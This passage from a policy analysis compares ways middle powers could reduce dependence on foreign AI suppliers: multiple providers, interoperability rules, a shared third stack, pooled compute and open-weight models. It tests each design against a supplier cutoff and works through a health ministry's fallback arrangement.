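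CSET writes for policymakers in Washington and expects the United States to stay closely tied to its allies' systems through chips, clouds and models even as the allies gain autonomy. The design's main weakness for an ally is that the layers hardest to build are the most likely to be left to American suppliers.

Tanner and colleagues propose "managed interdependence", which reduces the risks of depending on others through alliances and a choice of suppliers. They ask four questions about each layer:

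1. Would a disruption here hold up the rest of the stack?
2. Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
3. Are there real alternatives to the current supplier?
4. If not, can contracts, diversification or technical design reduce the risk?

For accelerator chips, most governments would answer "yes", "no" and "hardly any" to the first three questions. They can then only limit the damage, for example by storing spare chips. Applications have many suppliers, and a government can switch between them quickly. The method therefore tends to direct money to applications first and leave the dependence on chips in place.

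Tanner and colleagues include contractual guarantees among the remedies but acknowledge that these have limits under geopolitical stress. An American company can't promise a foreign ministry that it would disobey a US order to cut off service. They also warn of duplicated investment and half-empty public data centres. They advise the EU to concentrate computing capacity where energy is cheap and conditions are good instead of giving every member state a site. That would save money, but some members would depend on their neighbours.

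### Several suppliers, and rules that help customers switch

A government can also buy from several independent providers. India uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as a domestic one, ESDS. It relies heavily on Nvidia's chips but is exploring Google's TPUs and accelerators from AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova. This gives India some protection if one company fails or raises its prices. But all five chip suppliers and three of the four cloud companies are American. If the US government ordered them all to stop supplying India, only ESDS could keep operating, using the chips it already had.

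A second supplier costs extra even when nothing goes wrong, because the customer has to test its software on both systems, train staff to use both and perhaps give up a bulk discount. Competition rules can reduce these costs. Interoperability rules require providers to support common formats and interfaces, and portability rules let customers take their data and software with them. Tanner and colleagues want governments to include both requirements in technical standards and procurement. But neither rule creates the spare capacity that customers need when they switch.

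Regulators could go further and separate cloud businesses from model businesses. A cloud company would then have no model of its own to favour over those of the developers it supplies, but customers would lose any savings from running both businesses together.

Separation would do little against an order from the US government, since both halves of a divided Google would still be American. A European regulator could also find it hard to separate companies whose headquarters and most valuable assets are in the United States.

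### Sharing a stack among countries

Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) proposes a European-led alternative to the American and Chinese AI stacks. Possible partners include Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Each would contribute what it does best. For example, South Korea's Samsung designs chips for running models, and Japan's Canon and Nikon are developing lithography methods that might one day replace ASML's. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, could coordinate the project.

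Under the essay's proposal, the United States would ideally join too. American membership would bring money and technology, but part of the alternative would then come from the country most able to refuse service. The essay also expresses doubt that Europe would follow through. In the 2000s the EU pledged to raise research spending from 2% to 3% of GDP by 2010, but 25 years later spending had reached 2.1%.

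Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests a narrower arrangement called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what requires scale, such as large training runs, computing capacity and testing, while each country and its companies controlled their own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other services where buyers care who operates the system and under which country's law.

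Governments would support this by promising to buy the results. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, mostly unrelated to AI, and 1% of that would be €20 billion. International procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings wants governments to make full use of the security exceptions.

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called on independent countries to pool their computing capacity and investment to build an advanced open-source model that they would share, according to The Brussels Times' *French President slams international inaction on Gaza*. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and be able to audit the models it uses, Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

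The idea has some technical support. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably gather enough compute to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote the blueprint with researchers from six other institutions, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

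By a rough calculation, a pool of 100,000 chips, each running at the speed SK Telecom planned for its first model, would need about five months to supply the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. If each new generation of models took three times as much compute as the last, the same pool would need about 15 months for the next generation and nearly four years for the one after that.

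The blueprint also relies on talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people born in Canada or France who work in California and would have to be willing to move. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that middle powers share the cost of frontier development and also look for different, possibly cheaper, approaches to AI. A cheaper approach could spare them an expensive race, but nobody knows whether one exists.

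### How much protection a pool gives

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta propose a more modest pool, just large enough to run critical services during a disruption and evaluate AI systems independently. They answer the objection that pooling only spreads the same vulnerability over more countries by saying that the aim is to make dependence reversible. A coalition that can keep its hospitals running has time to negotiate, whereas a country with no fallback must accept the supplier's terms or go without.

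The reply is sound if the shared reserve is big enough. Suppose five countries each need 10,000 chips for essential services. If a supplier cuts off only one of them, a reserve of 10,000 chips is enough, and each country pays for 2,000. If all five lose service on the same day, that reserve covers only a fifth of what they need. The American order of June 2026 applied to all foreigners at once, so a coalition should plan for the second case. It would then need 50,000 chips, and sharing would save money mainly through bulk buying and common staff.

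Partners also have to decide how to share computing capacity. The Brookings plan for modular sovereignty gives members access in return for what they contribute, and requires a supermajority for major allocations so that no single country can block them. With seven members and a two-thirds rule, five would have to agree, so three could still block a decision. In a crisis, even a day's delay could be too long for a hospital. Members could avoid such delays by agreeing in advance how much capacity each would get and which services would come first.

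Outside pressure could break up a coalition before it has built anything. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In the draft, the department warns signatories that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The warning appears to be aimed at a Chinese organisation, but its wording could also cover an agreement among American allies to pool resources. Reuters, which reported the letter, could not determine whether officials would send it.

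The United States could also attach conditions to chip licences. Its partners have leverage too, because American companies need European lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, but the United States would have reason to consider its dependence on them before cutting its partners off.

### Funding and hardware by December 2026

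EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, is the main pooled scheme already operating. García-Herrero and Dutta treat it as evidence that countries can share computing infrastructure, though it falls short of the coalition they propose. A public supercomputer can train models, but it can act as a reserve for hospitals only after someone has installed and tested their software and given them priority.

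The EU's planned gigafactories have no machines yet. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. It hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. The first sites should open around mid-2028, and their chips will probably have to come from foreign suppliers.

Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra project, which plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, more than 50 times as many chips as SK Telecom used to train A.X K2. It aims to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Noetra is a national project, but Brookings suggests making it the basis of the first joint one.

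Other plans are at an earlier stage. At a summit in Paris in early December, eight large European companies promised to work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan centres for chip design. The French presidency says the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035, but Macron acknowledged that they had no fixed timelines or budgets, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). The European Commission was still working on a fund to invest in European technology companies.

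One smaller project focuses on replacing the chips themselves. IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026) describes a server, still in preparation, that will combine a processor from SiPearl in France with an AI accelerator from Axelera in the Netherlands. If it works, European buyers would depend less on American chip designers.

So far, Macron has only called for a shared frontier model. Reports of his speech mention no founding members, budget or site, and he leaves office in May 2027.

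### Open-weight models on local hardware

A country can run an open-weight model without joining a coalition. Groupe d'études géopolitiques argues that open systems are more resilient and let countries adapt AI to their own history, culture and public needs. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) reports that Mistral sells its open-weight models partly on this basis, and that customers can sometimes run them fully offline.

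If companies refuse to supply a country with new models, the model it has already installed keeps running but gradually falls behind the frontier. If only American companies refused, the country could still download a new French or Chinese model. However, users outside China have raised concerns that Chinese models favour their government's views on subjects including history, politics and medicine.

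The main objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for everyone in an evening. If it had released the weights, people would have kept their copies, and some could have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. Keeping a copy protects a ministry from losing access if the supplier withdraws the model, but it also makes it harder for regulators to stop criminals from using it.

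A ministry that downloads an existing model adds little to this danger, because the weights are already public. Macron's proposal could add much more, because an open frontier model as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders. The partners could share such a model only among themselves, but then each would have to protect it from theft, and a partner that left could keep a copy.

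### The supplier-refusal test

The table covers a case in which all suppliers from one country, including its chip designers, refuse service. The entries for proposed systems describe what those systems would do if governments built them as planned.

| Design | The next day | After a year | When the chips need replacing | Who gains control at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic partial sovereignty | Services that need only the layers under local control | The same services, if local staff can maintain them | New chips still come from abroad, unless chips are one of those layers | Agencies and companies that run those layers |
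| Managed interdependence | Services that can move to another country's supplier | More services, if partners have room | Spare chips first, then partners' supplies | Procurement officials and regulators |
| Third technology stack | Services already on partners' systems | Most of those services, with partners' models | Partners' own chips, if they succeed | National governments and large industrial companies |
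| Pooled compute | Priority services, up to the size of the pool | The same services, if members agree on upkeep | A shared stock, then foreign suppliers | Officials who allocate the country's share |
| Open-weight models on local hardware | Whatever the local machines can handle | The same work, with an older model or a new download | No growth without another chip supplier | Whoever runs the machines |
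| Several independent providers | Services with a provider in another country | More services, as customers move | Depends on the remaining providers' chip suppliers | Customers who choose among providers |
| Interoperability and separation rules | Nothing extra, though switching is easier | More services, if other providers have room | No direct help | Regulators, and customers who can switch |

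Every design is weakest when the chips need replacing. Spare accelerators would help with repairs, but they would fall behind newer chips while in storage. The designs also distribute power differently within a country. A government that buys from several providers and lets each hospital choose among them has less control than one that runs a single national system.

### A health ministry with a fallback

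Suppose a health ministry uses a foreign frontier model to summarise records, draft letters and help doctors check prescriptions. It also keeps an open-weight model on domestic servers. Hospitals send the foreign model a million requests a day, 200,000 of them for urgent work. Each domestic server can handle 20,000 requests a day, so the ministry needs ten servers for the urgent work and buys twelve to have two spare.

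If the foreign supplier refuses service, the hospitals' software sends urgent requests to the domestic servers. The other 800,000 requests wait, or staff do the work themselves. This works only if the ministry has already connected the software, tested it with the open-weight model and practised the switch. The records and the login system must also be available without the foreign supplier. If hospitals keep their records on the same company's cloud, the domestic servers won't be able to access them.

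The open-weight fallback may also make more mistakes. Suppose the frontier model makes a serious error on one in 1,000 urgent requests and the fallback on three. With 200,000 urgent requests a day, serious errors would rise from 200 to 600 a day, and doctors would have to catch the extra 400. The ministry should therefore test the fallback on each task separately. It might keep using AI to summarise records but return prescription checks to pharmacists.

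If 5% of the servers failed each year and the ministry couldn't replace them, capacity would fall below what the urgent work requires now after about three and a half years. If urgent requests also grew by 20% a year, capacity would fall short after about nine months, while most of the chips still worked.

The fallback also gives the ministry some leverage in ordinary times, because it can more easily refuse a large price increase if its urgent work can continue while it looks for another supplier. But the fallback doesn't keep patients' data away from the foreign company, because hospitals still send it a million requests a day. The ministry could send the most sensitive records to the domestic model all the time, as the Swiss canton of Ticino does with confidential documents. This would keep the servers busy and the staff in practice, but the ministry would need extra capacity, or it would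 have to postpone some of that work in an emergency.

The domestic servers do not protect patients from their own government. A ministry that controls both the records and the model could search for people who had sought a particular treatment, and no foreign company's terms of service would prevent it. Hospitals could reduce this risk by running their own copies of the model and keeping their own records, while an independent body inspects how they and the ministry use them. Separate copies would cost more than a single national service.
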